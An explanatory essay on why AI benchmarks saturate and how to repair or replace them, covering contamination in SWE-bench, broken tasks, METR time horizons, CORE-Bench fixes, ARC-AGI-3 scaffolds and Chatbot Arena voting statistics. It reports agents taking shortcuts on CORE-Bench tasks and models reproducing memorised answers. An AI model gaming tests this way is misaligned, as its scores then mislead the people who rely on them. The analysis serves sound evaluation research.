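The best reason for a benchmark to be saturated is that the models have mastered the task. If every leading model can add two-digit numbers, a test of two-digit addition should be saturated and needs no repair. But a score near 100% is weaker evidence of mastery than it seems. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam. The prompts come in families of four close variants. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on single attempts, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across a family.

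Much of that fall is arithmetic, because a model that is right 97% of the time, independently on each prompt, gets four in a row right only 89% of the time. The lower figure is still the relevant one for someone who relies on the system all week. It also separates the models better, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4% among the top five.

Another cause is optimisation against the test, as Goodhart's law predicts. A developer who never sees the questions can still write thousands of practice problems in the same format, adjust the prompts, and keep whichever version of the model scores best. The link between age and saturation fits this explanation, but the researchers acknowledge that they can't identify the mechanism from their data.

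Evaluators can test whether familiarity with a benchmark's public questions has raised scores by writing new questions to the same specification and checking whether scores drop. Scale AI keeps a private set of questions for Humanity's Last Exam for this purpose. If a model scored 45% on the public questions and 35% on equally hard private ones, ten points of its score would reflect familiarity with the public set. That comparison alone couldn't show whether the developer had tuned the model to the exam's style or the model had been trained on the questions themselves.

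### SWE-bench Verified: contamination and faulty tests

Contamination means that a model has seen the questions themselves. The best-documented recent case, SWE-bench Verified, also involves faulty items. It is a set of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI released in August 2024. Each task gives the model a problem report from a public Python project and the code from before the problem was fixed. The model writes a fix, and hidden tests check whether it works and leaves the rest of the software intact. OpenAI had already tried to remove bad tasks by having three engineers independently review each of 1,699 candidates.

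The best score then rose more slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks (about 82).

The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was tests that required some unstated detail. One task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a working solution that uses another name fails. A further 18.8% of the audited tasks had tests for features that nobody had requested. In one case, the original programmer had fixed three problems at once, and the tests check all three although the description covers only one.

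The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks, though people often quote it as if it covered the whole benchmark. The reviewers looked only at tasks that a strong model had trouble with, where one would expect to find impossible tasks. The 82 tasks they found faulty are about 16% of the full set. If none of those could be solved as written, the highest score a model could honestly get would be about 84%, and the leading model had already scored 80.9%. Because models tend to pass tasks with lax tests, this selection could also easily miss tests that accept bad code.

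Contamination can raise a model's score above the maximum possible without prior knowledge of the solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't mention. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that Django, the software in question, had introduced this parameter around version 4.1.

To find out how widespread this was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each task for up to 15 turns. Because GPT-5 had the answers, another model checked that it hadn't revealed too much. All three models could reproduce specific details of some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash, when given only a task's identification number, reproduced details of the description and the exact fix, including line numbers.

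This is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the answers, but it doesn't show how much this raised their scores. OpenAI's conclusion that rising scores increasingly reflect exposure is plausible, since it says models were more likely to succeed on problems they had seen, but it gives no figure. An evaluator could estimate the effect by comparing scores on memorised and unmemorised tasks of similar difficulty.

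### SWE-bench Pro: a wide spread with broken tasks

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. By July 2026 OpenAI had audited this benchmark too, and *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports the results. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decisions, found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark), and a separate review by five engineers per task found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

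The best model scored 80.3% even though 30% of the tasks are broken, so it must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some have lax tests that accept incomplete fixes, which the engineers named as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark. On others, a model may have guessed or remembered the unstated detail. An evaluator therefore can't correct a score by adding back the share of broken tasks, because some of them lower scores and others raise them.

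SWE-bench Pro also shows the limits of any test for saturation. Models' scores on it rose from 23% to 80% in eight months, so it clearly distinguishes old models from new ones. But a benchmark can do that and still have faulty items, which is why a low S does not replace the checks on validity.

### METR's time horizons: too few hard tasks

A benchmark can also saturate when every item is sound but too few are hard. If the leading models all solve the same 350 of 400 questions, only the other 50 can distinguish between them.

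METR, a research organisation, ran into this problem with its well-known chart of AI models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes human programmers. METR paid programmers to complete tasks that ranged from a few seconds to many hours, and recorded their times. To estimate a model's time horizon, it needs shorter tasks that the model mostly solves and longer ones that it mostly fails.

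By February 2026, METR was running out of tasks that the best models couldn't do. Its longest tasks took people about 30 hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 12 hours (confidence interval 5 to 66 hours). METR's Joel Becker told Timothy B. Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved an estimate of 14.5 hours to something like 8 or 20. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

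On a percentage scale, saturation pushes the top scores close together. Here it widened the uncertainty instead, and the estimates could keep rising while becoming less informative. Someone who looked only at the points on the chart would have seen progress accelerating but couldn't have known how much of the acceleration was real.

Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but adding them is expensive. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on one 160-hour task costs at least $8,000. Many experienced programmers would also have to leave their jobs for weeks to do it.

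*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the update METR published on 20 November 2026. Its full title includes the warning that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

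So there was still plenty of room for improvement on tasks that require judgement, but little left on the older programming tasks. Many of the things people want from AI systems are more like the tasks that require judgement. Benchmarks contain few of these, largely because they are harder to score.

### How long recent benchmarks lasted

Headroom is the gap between the best score so far and the highest achievable score. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) recommends that the best models start at 0.1% to 10% on a new benchmark, and considers a benchmark that starts at 80% already dead. This is reasonable, but recent benchmarks suggest that a low starting score doesn't delay saturation for long.

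Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions at roughly doctoral level. When the exam launched in January 2025, the best model scored 8.3% (Live Science, *Acing this new AI exam — which its creators say is the toughest*, 2026). Later that year, the leading models scored about 25% (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, 2025). Scores rose even faster on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of a collection of research-level maths problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best score rose from about 5% to 97.6%, after which Epoch AI, which runs the test, declared it saturated.

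| Benchmark | Early best score | Later best score | Time between | Change to the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 43.9% (2020) | 90.2% (2025) | About 5 years | None to the original; about 6.5% of questions contain errors |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 8.3% (January 2025) | 48.4% (February 2026) | 13 months | By October 2026, one major index used a 1,000-question version |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026) | 14 months | Corrected set of 43 problems replaced the original 50 in June 2026 |
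| SWE-bench Pro | 23.3% | 80.3% (by July 2026) | 8 months | None, but OpenAI judged about 30% of tasks broken |

The two FrontierMath scores come from different sets of problems, so the rise from 5% to 97.6% isn't an exact measure of progress. Epoch's update addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and correcting an answer key can raise a model's score even if the model hasn't improved. But no plausible correction would account for a rise this large.

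Early scores on Humanity's Last Exam were low partly because of how its organisers chose the questions. They tested more than 70,000 submissions on existing models and rejected any that the models answered correctly, which left about 13,000 for experts to review. Those models were bound to do badly on the remaining questions. A new model with different weaknesses could score higher without being better overall, so some of the early gains may reflect this selection.

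A benchmark's headroom and resolution can also run out at different times. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methodology of the model-ranking company Artificial Analysis, lists the original Humanity's Last Exam, MATH-500, MMLU-Pro and LiveCodeBench as legacy tests. Several tests in the company's current index are small, such as Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has 66 tasks. If two models each solved about half of them on a single run, the gap between their scores would have to reach about 17 percentage points to be statistically significant. Artificial Analysis runs each task three times, which reduces the noise from individual runs but not the uncertainty from which 66 tasks were chosen. A benchmark like this could stop separating the best models while half of its tasks remained unsolved.

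## What to do with a saturated benchmark

A saturated benchmark can still be used to check that an update hasn't broken anything. El Filali and Bedar distinguish this from two other reasons for evaluating a model: ranking it against others and finding out what the best systems can do. Suppose a medical app scores 98% on a set of exam questions. The test can't help the company choose between the top five models, but a drop to 78% after an update would reveal a serious fault. A much harder test, on which the app had only ever scored 5%, could hardly have revealed it, because the score had little room to fall.

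An evaluator who needs a ranking has to replace the saturated benchmark with a harder one, keep refreshing its items, correct its faults, or keep the tasks and measure more than accuracy.

### The case for a harder test

People who favour replacing a saturated benchmark argue mainly that a harder one leaves more room for scores to rise. According to El Filali and Bedar, Ofir Press, who created the SWE-bench coding test, recommends what he calls a "-200%" mindset, which means writing questions so hard that models could become three times better and still score zero. Taken literally, this produces a test that can't rank models when it is released, so it is useful only if models later solve some of the questions.

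A hard test also gives developers a clear target. The ARC-AGI series, which the ARC Prize Foundation now runs, is probably the best example. Each puzzle in the first version, from 2019, shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that a 2020 contest drew 913 teams and had a winning score of about 20%. The 2024 contest offered over $1 million in prizes and drew 1,430 teams, and the best score on the private puzzles was 53.5%. The foundation also credits the puzzles with detecting the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, at a time when making the older kind of model larger barely raised scores.

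The foundation describes its subject as the "residual gap" between AI and human intelligence, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) gives the design aim as "easy for humans, hard for AI". A test with that aim has to be replaced once it becomes easy for AI. Most human-centred objectives don't depend on what is hard for AI. People's questions about their medicines, for example, don't get harder each year, so a test that gets harder each year will gradually stop resembling them.

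In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) call the usual practice "retire-and-replace" and object that the new test tends to miss the same things as the old one. If an exam on drug interactions doesn't measure cost, consistency or whether users can check the answers, a harder version won't either.

Replacing benchmarks also makes progress hard to track. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) examined 57 model cards, the documents that laboratories publish with their flagship models. In a typical card, only a third of the results on agentic benchmarks (those in which a model carries out a task over many steps) used the same test, version and scaffold as the laboratory's previous flagship. Saturation causes only part of this turnover, since contamination and other problems also contribute.

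### Changing the score instead of the tasks

Dong and colleagues argue that much saturation comes from pass/fail scoring. ALE-Bench has 40 programming contests in which every entry receives points. When Dong and colleagues counted a run as a pass if it matched the median human contestant, five models passed 39 of the 40 contests and the top ten models were statistically tied, even though nearly half of all runs beat the median contestant.

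Raising the pass mark to the level of the contest winner split the newest models into two groups. But 89% of the earlier models then scored zero on every task, so the higher pass mark only shifted the range of ability the test could measure. Awarding graded credit for the same runs split the newest top ten into three groups without reducing any earlier model's score to zero.

For a quantity J, such as a program's running time, their graded score is

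s = log(J / J_base) / log(J_ref / J_base)

J_base is a weak baseline and J_ref is a strong human reference. The score ranges from 0 to 3, and a run that fails the basic validity check gets 0. Suppose the baseline program takes 100 seconds and the expert's takes 25. A program that takes 50 seconds scores 0.5, one that matches the expert scores 1, and one that takes 12.5 seconds scores 1.5. Each halving of the time adds half a point, so programs faster than the expert's can still score higher.

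The benefit depends on the task having such a quantity. Only 18 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work, compare a number with a threshold. Dong and colleagues re-ran 13 of those and recorded the number. On one task, which three models always passed, Claude Opus 5 typically made the program 10.9 times faster, while the other two made it 1.3 times faster. They found no tasks of this kind in their samples from three other benchmarks. On MLE-bench, where pass/fail scoring already separated the leading models, graded credit made the differences less clear.

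Graded credit therefore looks like a good fix for tests of speed or cost. It could also work for some human-centred measures, such as the minutes a user needs to check an answer, but not for whether the system interpreted the question correctly, because that isn't a quantity with a logarithm.

### Refreshing the items

Refreshing a benchmark means regularly replacing old questions with new ones. This deals with questions that have leaked into training data, but it doesn't guarantee that scores will spread out. LiveBench adds new questions to deal with leakage, yet its scores were among the most tightly bunched in the study that introduced the saturation index.

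New questions also make old scores hard to compare with new ones, because the new set may be easier or harder. The standard remedy is to run a few reference systems on both sets. If three of them average 80% on the old questions and 68% on the new ones, the new set is about 12 points harder at that level, and a new system that scores 75% on it would score roughly 87% on the old set. Dong and colleagues tried a version of this on two halves of ALE-Bench. Re-running three reference agents linked the halves almost as accurately as re-running every old model, to within 1 to 3 points.

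Fresh questions also don't stop developers from training on imitations of the test. A model can generate, solve and check millions of similar puzzles, enough to cover nearly everything a new version of the test might contain. The ARC Prize Foundation believes this has happened, intentionally or not, to the first two versions of its benchmark. As evidence, it reports that Gemini 3 Deep Think used the benchmark's colour numbering in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither the numbering nor the name of the test. This shows that the model was familiar with the format, but not how much that familiarity affected its score.

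### Correcting the faults in CORE-Bench

CORE-Bench tests whether an AI agent can reproduce the results of a scientific paper. In the hard version, the agent gets the paper's code, data and README file. It has to install the right software, run the analysis and answer questions about the output, such as what the highest value in a figure is. Nadgir and colleagues revisited the benchmark in 2026, after Nicholas Carlini submitted an agent that scored near the maximum once he had corrected a few grading errors by hand.

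The researchers went through the agents' logs, which record every command and its result. A language model flagged suspicious passages according to a written rubric, and they then read the flagged logs and those of all failed tasks. They checked whether the agent had in fact done the work correctly in each failure, and whether it had run the analysis in each success.

Of the 45 tasks, 15 were faulty. Seven had grading errors, four were unsolvable (one needed data from a dead web address), three had unclear or mistaken questions, and one had the wrong answer in its key. Twenty tasks, including four of the faulty ones, had shortcuts. In one, the agent had to say which label belonged to the blue line in a plot, and it could guess because the plotting software assigns colours in a fixed order. In total, 31 tasks needed attention. The researchers removed 16, edited 15 and added ten new ones to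 make CORE-Bench v1.1, a corrected benchmark of 39 tasks.

Many of these faults would have been hard to find earlier. Older agents often failed while installing the software, so they didn't get far enough to take a shortcut or contradict the answer key. In one case, the benchmark's creators had run a paper's code three times and got the same answer each time. Several agents then gave a different answer with no visible mistake, which led the researchers to run the code twice more and discover that the result varied.

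The corrected version was still saturated. The best agent solved all 39 tasks and several others missed only one. The corrections made the scores more trustworthy but didn't make them useful again for ranking agents.

Dong and colleagues got a somewhat better result when they applied stricter tests to SWE-bench Verified. The tests rejected 17.7% of the median agent's accepted solutions and cut the group statistically tied for first place from 23 agents to five, but they still couldn't separate any agent from its immediate neighbour on the leaderboard. Correcting a benchmark before replacing it is still worthwhile, because authors who don't know what was wrong with the old test are likely to repeat its flaws.

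### Consistency and calibration

The remaining option is to keep the tasks and measure other things. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), the study behind the saturation index, notes that a single accuracy score can hide differences in how models behave across skills or inputs. Nadgir and colleagues looked for such differences among the agents on CORE-Bench v1.1.

Consistency is how often repeated attempts at a task have the same result. Of two agents with 90% accuracy, one might always fail the same tenth of the tasks, while the other might fail every task one time in ten. Users can learn to avoid the first agent's weak spots, but they can't predict when the second will fail. The researchers ran five models five more times each in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding scaffold. The more accurate agents were also more consistent, which is almost unavoidable near the maximum score because an agent that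 passes nearly every task has little room to vary. Consistency therefore added less to the ranking than one might hope.

Calibration is the match between an agent's stated confidence and its success rate. After each run, the researchers asked the agent how confident it was. Stated confidence averaged 32%, but the agents passed 93% of the time. They tended to be less confident when more of their commands had failed, although failed commands were unrelated to whether the final answer was right.

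A simple correction could make an agent's average confidence match its accuracy. An agent that said "93%" every time could be perfectly calibrated overall, but its confidence wouldn't help a user decide which answers to check. Users need discrimination, meaning higher confidence on right answers than on wrong ones, and no agent did clearly better than chance. Checking only the answers with the lowest stated confidence would uncover about as many errors as checking the same number at random.

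This finding is more useful to anyone who has to rely on these agents than a more precise accuracy score would be. But all five agents share the weakness it exposes, so it doesn't help anyone choose between them. It is also less certain than the gap in calibration. If each agent attempted all 39 tasks five times, a 93% pass rate leaves only about 14 failures per agent, too few to detect modest discrimination. The agents might also have given different figures if the researchers had worded the question differently.

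### Cost and scaffold

The leaders differed more in cost than in score. GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 at its high reasoning setting both scored 97.4%, but GPT-5.3-Codex cost about 60% less. Dong and colleagues found a similar spread on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where the typical cost of a run ranged from $0.44 to $2.47 among four agents whose pass rates were statistically tied. The cheapest of the four used the model with the highest price per token (the unit of text by which providers charge), so token prices are a poor guide to the cost of a run.

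An agent that costs more to run can cost the user less overall if it fails less often. Suppose agent A costs $1 a run and succeeds 90% of the time, while agent B costs $2 and succeeds 97% of the time. If each failure takes a person $30 worth of time to find and fix, the average total is $4.00 a run for A and $2.90 for B.

The largest differences came from the scaffold. The table shows accuracy on the 39 tasks:

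| Model | Developer's own scaffold | CORE-Agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 94.9% | 51.3% | 84.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.7% | 82.1% | 82.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.3% | 100% | 82.1% |

CORE-Agent was the worst scaffold for GPT-5.4 and the best for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4 may have done badly in CORE-Agent because it often tried to read answers off an image of a figure. According to the logs, it did this in 56% of runs, compared with 1% in Codex CLI. Reading a figure usually worked if the paper's code had run properly, but only about half the time if the agent had given up on running the code.

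Agents with the same score can also fail on different tasks. Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in both CORE-Agent and OpenCode, but its results differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. A company that switched from one to the other would get different mistakes even though accuracy stayed the same.

The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because some reasoning settings differed and CORE-Agent had five hours per task instead of 45 minutes, but it is hard to see how extra time could explain a score of 51.3%. The scaffold's version also matters. GPT-5.1 scored about 40% higher in one release of Codex CLI than in a later one, so evaluators should record the scaffold's version number along with the model's name. None of the scores in the table can measure how people work with an agent, but Nadgir and colleagues also studied this in a small trial.

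### Testing generalisation

High accuracy might mean only that developers have adapted their systems to the test. To find out, an evaluator can change something about the tasks while keeping the construct the same. For the medicines app, where the construct is whether users can tell right answers from wrong ones, there are at least three things to change:

- **The field:** ask about asthma inhalers if the original questions were about blood-pressure drugs.
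- **The format:** use rambling voice messages in place of tidy typed questions.
- **The rules:** supply a new guideline with a different maximum dose and see whether the app applies it.

A lower score on the new tasks isn't enough to show a failure to generalise, because the new tasks may be harder. A comparison group helps estimate how much of the drop is due to difficulty. Suppose users of the app make the right decision 75% of the time on the old questions and 62% on the new ones, while pharmacists who judge the same replies fall from 95% to 90%. Difficulty then probably accounts for about five of the 13 points, and the other eight are a better estimate of the failure to generalise than the full 13.

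CORE-Bench draws on computer science, medicine and social science. Nadgir and colleagues assembled a transfer set of 19 tasks mostly from other fields, CORE-Bench OOD ("out of distribution"), with ten from engineering, five from physics, two from economics and two from computer science. They tested 12 agents on it, all in Codex CLI. Scores ranged from 84.2% to 100%, and the top five were again statistically tied. On average, the agents scored 94.0% on the corrected benchmark and 90.8% on the transfer set.

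This is decent evidence against a collapse in new fields. An agent with a true success rate of 85% would solve all 19 tasks only about 5% of the time, so a perfect score makes a rate far below that unlikely. But 19 tasks are too few to distinguish a rate of 90% from one of 99%, or to detect a moderate drop. GPT-5.4 at medium reasoning scored 94.9% on the corrected benchmark and 89.5% on the transfer set. The 95% margin of error on that difference is about 15 points, so the results are compatible with anything from a 21-point fall to a 10-point rise.

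Small task sets can still show large effects. GPT-5.4 scored 94.9% in one scaffold and 51.3% in another, a gap far too large to be noise, even with 39 tasks.

The transfer scores may also be slightly high, because the researchers removed five tasks after examining those that Codex CLI agents had got wrong. The five may well have been faulty, but looking for faults among failed tasks is more likely to remove tasks that lower the scores. And the change of field was fairly mild, because agents still had to install software, run a paper's code and report a number.

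### ARC-AGI-3: unfamiliar rules

ARC-AGI-3 changes the rules in every environment. According to *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026), the earlier ARC puzzles test whether a system can adapt from one task to the next, while ARC-AGI-3 also tests whether it revises its ideas within a task as evidence comes in.

Each environment is a small game on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player isn't told the goal or the controls, and has to work out how to win each level by making moves and seeing what changes. To check that two games were really different, the designers tested whether one program less than half as long as two separate solutions could solve both. They published 25 games as a demonstration and kept 110 private. The private games are harder and deliberately unlike the public ones, so practising on the public set helps less.

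The score for a level is a typical human's number of moves divided by the AI's, squared, with a cap for unusually fast solutions. If the human needs 10 moves and the AI needs 20, the AI gets 25%. Levels are weighted by their position, so later ones count for more. In a game with five levels, an AI that solves only the first three, using twice as many moves as the human, gets (1 + 2 + 3)/15 × 25%, or 10%. A system that scores 10% may therefore have solved more than half the levels.

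The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games also needs care, because the designers required only that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finish it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

When the benchmark launched in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50%. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%. OpenAI found that the official scaffold threw away the model's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest messages when the record grew too long, so the model had to keep relearning the game. With its reasoning kept and long records summarised, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

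ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for the next model under two scaffolds. The Standard one is the same for every provider and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own features to preserve hidden reasoning and condense long records. These are the scores and total costs on the 55 semi-private games at three settings for how much the model reasons:

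| Reasoning setting | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |

With the adapter, the benchmark is saturated and can't separate Astra with reasoning from Astra without it, but the same games still separate the settings widely with the Standard scaffold. Saturation can therefore depend on the scaffold as well as on the tasks and models.

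Many people compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. The technology site TNW did too, and later corrected itself in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Sol's score came from the Standard scaffold, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on the same scaffold, which is still a very large rise in about two months.

Astra's Standard score is better for comparing models from different companies because, as Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* notes, rival developers can't use OpenAI's adapter. The adapter score is probably closer to what users would get from an OpenAI product, since the company says it uses the same two features in ChatGPT and Codex.

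The foundation originally objected to special scaffolds because people had written them for particular games. One such scaffold raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but left it at 0% on another. That objection barely applies to the adapter, because keeping a record of reasoning is useful for nearly any long task.

Astra's result is strong evidence that a model can learn unfamiliar rules quickly. With the adapter at the maximum setting, it needed fewer moves than the median human on 96% of levels. However, outsiders can't check whether its training included imitations of the games, and ARC Prize stresses that the games have fixed mechanics and definite goals. They don't test how a model responds to a person who asks for health advice but leaves out the most important symptom, misunderstands the reply or changes their mind about what they want.

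## Measuring interaction quality with ratings, votes and automated judges

The most direct way to find out whether a system works well with people is to ask them to rate a conversation they have just had or to choose between two systems' answers. A cheaper option is an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output in place of a person. All of these methods cost far less than a trial that measures what people do afterwards, but they produce opinions about the exchange, which can be wrong about how much it helped.

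### User ratings and rising standards

Users can rate an interaction with a thumbs-up button, a score from one to five, or a short questionnaire. A questionnaire can include separate questions about whether the system understood the request, how much effort the interaction took and whether the user would come back, so developers learn more about what to fix than they would from a single score.

Most people never press a rating button, and those who do may not be typical. Suppose 800 of an app's 1,000 users are happy with it and 200 are not, but only 2% of the happy users press thumbs-up while 10% of the unhappy users press thumbs-down. The company receives 16 thumbs-up and 20 thumbs-down, so it sees 44% approval for an app that 80% of its users like. Asking a random sample of users avoids this problem if most of them reply.

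People's standards can also rise while their preferences between models stay the same. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied this with data from Chatbot Arena, where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for one of them, a tie or "both are bad". They used about 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions never changed. In 14 pairs that people judged often in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, with an increase in every pair. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024.

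Changes in prompts, languages and the site's interface didn't explain the rise. It also appeared within individual voters over time, but the site identifies voters by network address, so it may sometimes count several people as one voter.

A company that tracks only its satisfaction score can mistake a drift in how users rate for a decline in its product. It can measure the drift by keeping an old, frozen version in the survey. If satisfaction falls from 80% to 77% over a year for the current version and from 75% to 69% for the frozen one, the current version has gained three points relative to the frozen one. Chen and colleagues tried a similar correction, using other models' votes to estimate the drift, and it cut the average rise in "both are bad" votes from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

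### Pairwise votes and the Bradley-Terry model

Votes stay reliable longer than ratings because choosing between two answers doesn't require a fixed standard. But a system's raw win rate depends on which opponents it faced. The Bradley-Terry model, from 1952, corrects for this.

It gives each system i a strength sᵢ and assumes that the chance of beating system j is i's share of their combined strength:

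P(i beats j) = sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ)

The odds that i wins are therefore sᵢ / sⱼ. If βᵢ is the natural logarithm of sᵢ, the logarithm of the odds is simply βᵢ − βⱼ, and the formula becomes

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(βᵢ − βⱼ))

Software estimates the strengths by finding the values that make the observed votes most probable. If A beats B in 60 of 100 votes, the odds are 60/40, or 1.5. If B also beats C at odds of 1.5, A should beat C at odds of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, or 69% of the time, even if nobody has compared the two.

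Leaderboards usually convert β to the Elo scale, which comes from chess:

Rᵢ = 1000 + 400βᵢ / ln 10

The 1000 is an arbitrary midpoint. The 400 means that a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of ten to one. Putting R into the earlier formula gives

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^−(Rᵢ − Rⱼ)/400)

A model with a 50-point lead on a leaderboard wins about 57% of comparisons (1/(1 + 10^−0.125) ≈ 1/1.75), so voters still prefer its rival's answer in about 43 out of 100. A 100-point lead means winning 64%.

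The basic Elo algorithm updates ratings after every contest, so the final ratings depend on the order of the contests. Chatbot Arena first used this algorithm, but its operators found the ratings too noisy and switched to fitting the Bradley-Terry model to all votes at once, as *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) recounts. With direct comparisons between two models, a 50-point lead still needs about 190 decisive votes to be statistically significant, and a 10-point lead needs about 4,600.

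The model also assumes that a single rating can capture each system's quality. If A writes better poems and B writes better code, their ranking depends on how many voters ask for poems. Because only the differences between ratings matter, the model can't show whether either answer was good.

### What moves votes

In August 2024 the research group that then ran Chatbot Arena published LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), which showed that the ranking changed when the model allowed for the length of answers and their formatting. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, have since done a more detailed version of this analysis on Compar:IA, a similar site that the French government runs. They used about 137,000 votes on 116 models and added the differences in style between the two answers to the Bradley-Terry model:

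log-odds that i wins = βᵢ − βⱼ + γ₁Δ₁ + γ₂Δ₂ + …

Each Δ is a difference between the two answers, such as how much more bold text one has, and each γ measures how strongly that difference is associated with winning. With length, formatting and language accounted for together, an answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 11% higher odds of winning. This is equivalent to about 18 Elo points, enough for the answer with more bold text to win 53% of otherwise even contests. Greater length was worth about 14 points and a more varied vocabulary about 27.

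Bold text appeared to have a much larger effect, at 27% higher odds, when tested without the other features. Long answers tend to have more bold text and more lists, so the data can't fully separate their effects. The data also can't show that voters were fooled, because a better answer may also be better organised.

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had people and language models judge deliberately flawed answers. The judges rated answers with factual errors above ones that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. This is a serious problem for votes on answers about health or law, where the people asking often know too little to spot a factual error.

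Most votes also reflect very short conversations. On Compar:IA, 89% followed a single question and answer, so they could hardly have measured whether a system recovers from a misunderstanding. In longer conversations, the advantage of bold text fell from 16% higher odds of winning a vote to 3%, while the advantage of varied vocabulary barely changed. Users may give formatting less weight once they have worked with an answer. But they choose whether to continue, so short and long conversations may also differ in other ways.

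It is hard to check whether the voters represent a wider population. The Chatbot Arena data that Chen and colleagues used include a coded network address and the language of the prompt, but not the voter's age, job or education. The Compar:IA data have no user identifier. People who visit a website to compare chatbots are probably more interested in AI than the typical patient or pensioner, and collecting more votes from the same group would not fix that.

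The mix of prompts can change too. Since May 2026, the site's operators, now called Arena, have counted votes from ordinary chats converted into two-model contests. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), these chats involve longer and harder prompts and more coding. The voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. Arena now corrects for both biases with extra terms in the Bradley-Terry model.

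### Selective testing on Chatbot Arena

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site was unfair in a more basic way, because some companies had tested many private versions under anonymous names and published only the result they chose. Their data covered 243 models. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4, while academic laboratories tested none. Some of the researchers work for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

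Publishing only the best-rated of several versions inflates scores because every rating contains some luck. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which received ratings of 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 21 points, so the standard error was about 11. If a company tested 27 equally good versions with that standard error and published the best, the published rating would be about 22 points too high on average. That corresponds to a predicted win rate of 53% against an equally good model.

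Arena replied that the scores of the identical copies had overlapping margins of error. This is true but doesn't answer the objection, because a company that can pick the highest score benefits from this kind of noise. Arena's criticism of the paper's simulation is more convincing. The simulated gain depends on an assumed spread of scores, and the paper gives inconsistent figures for the gain (about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 from 20 in another). Arena estimates that the gain is 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that it disappears as new votes come in.

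Arena is largely right about luck, because a score that used only votes cast after the company had chosen its version would be free of this bias. But some versions are better at winning votes than others, and a version that wins through flattery or formatting would keep its advantage in the new votes. Arena considers it good if testing helps companies find the version that people prefer, but this is good only to the extent that votes measure what is good for people.

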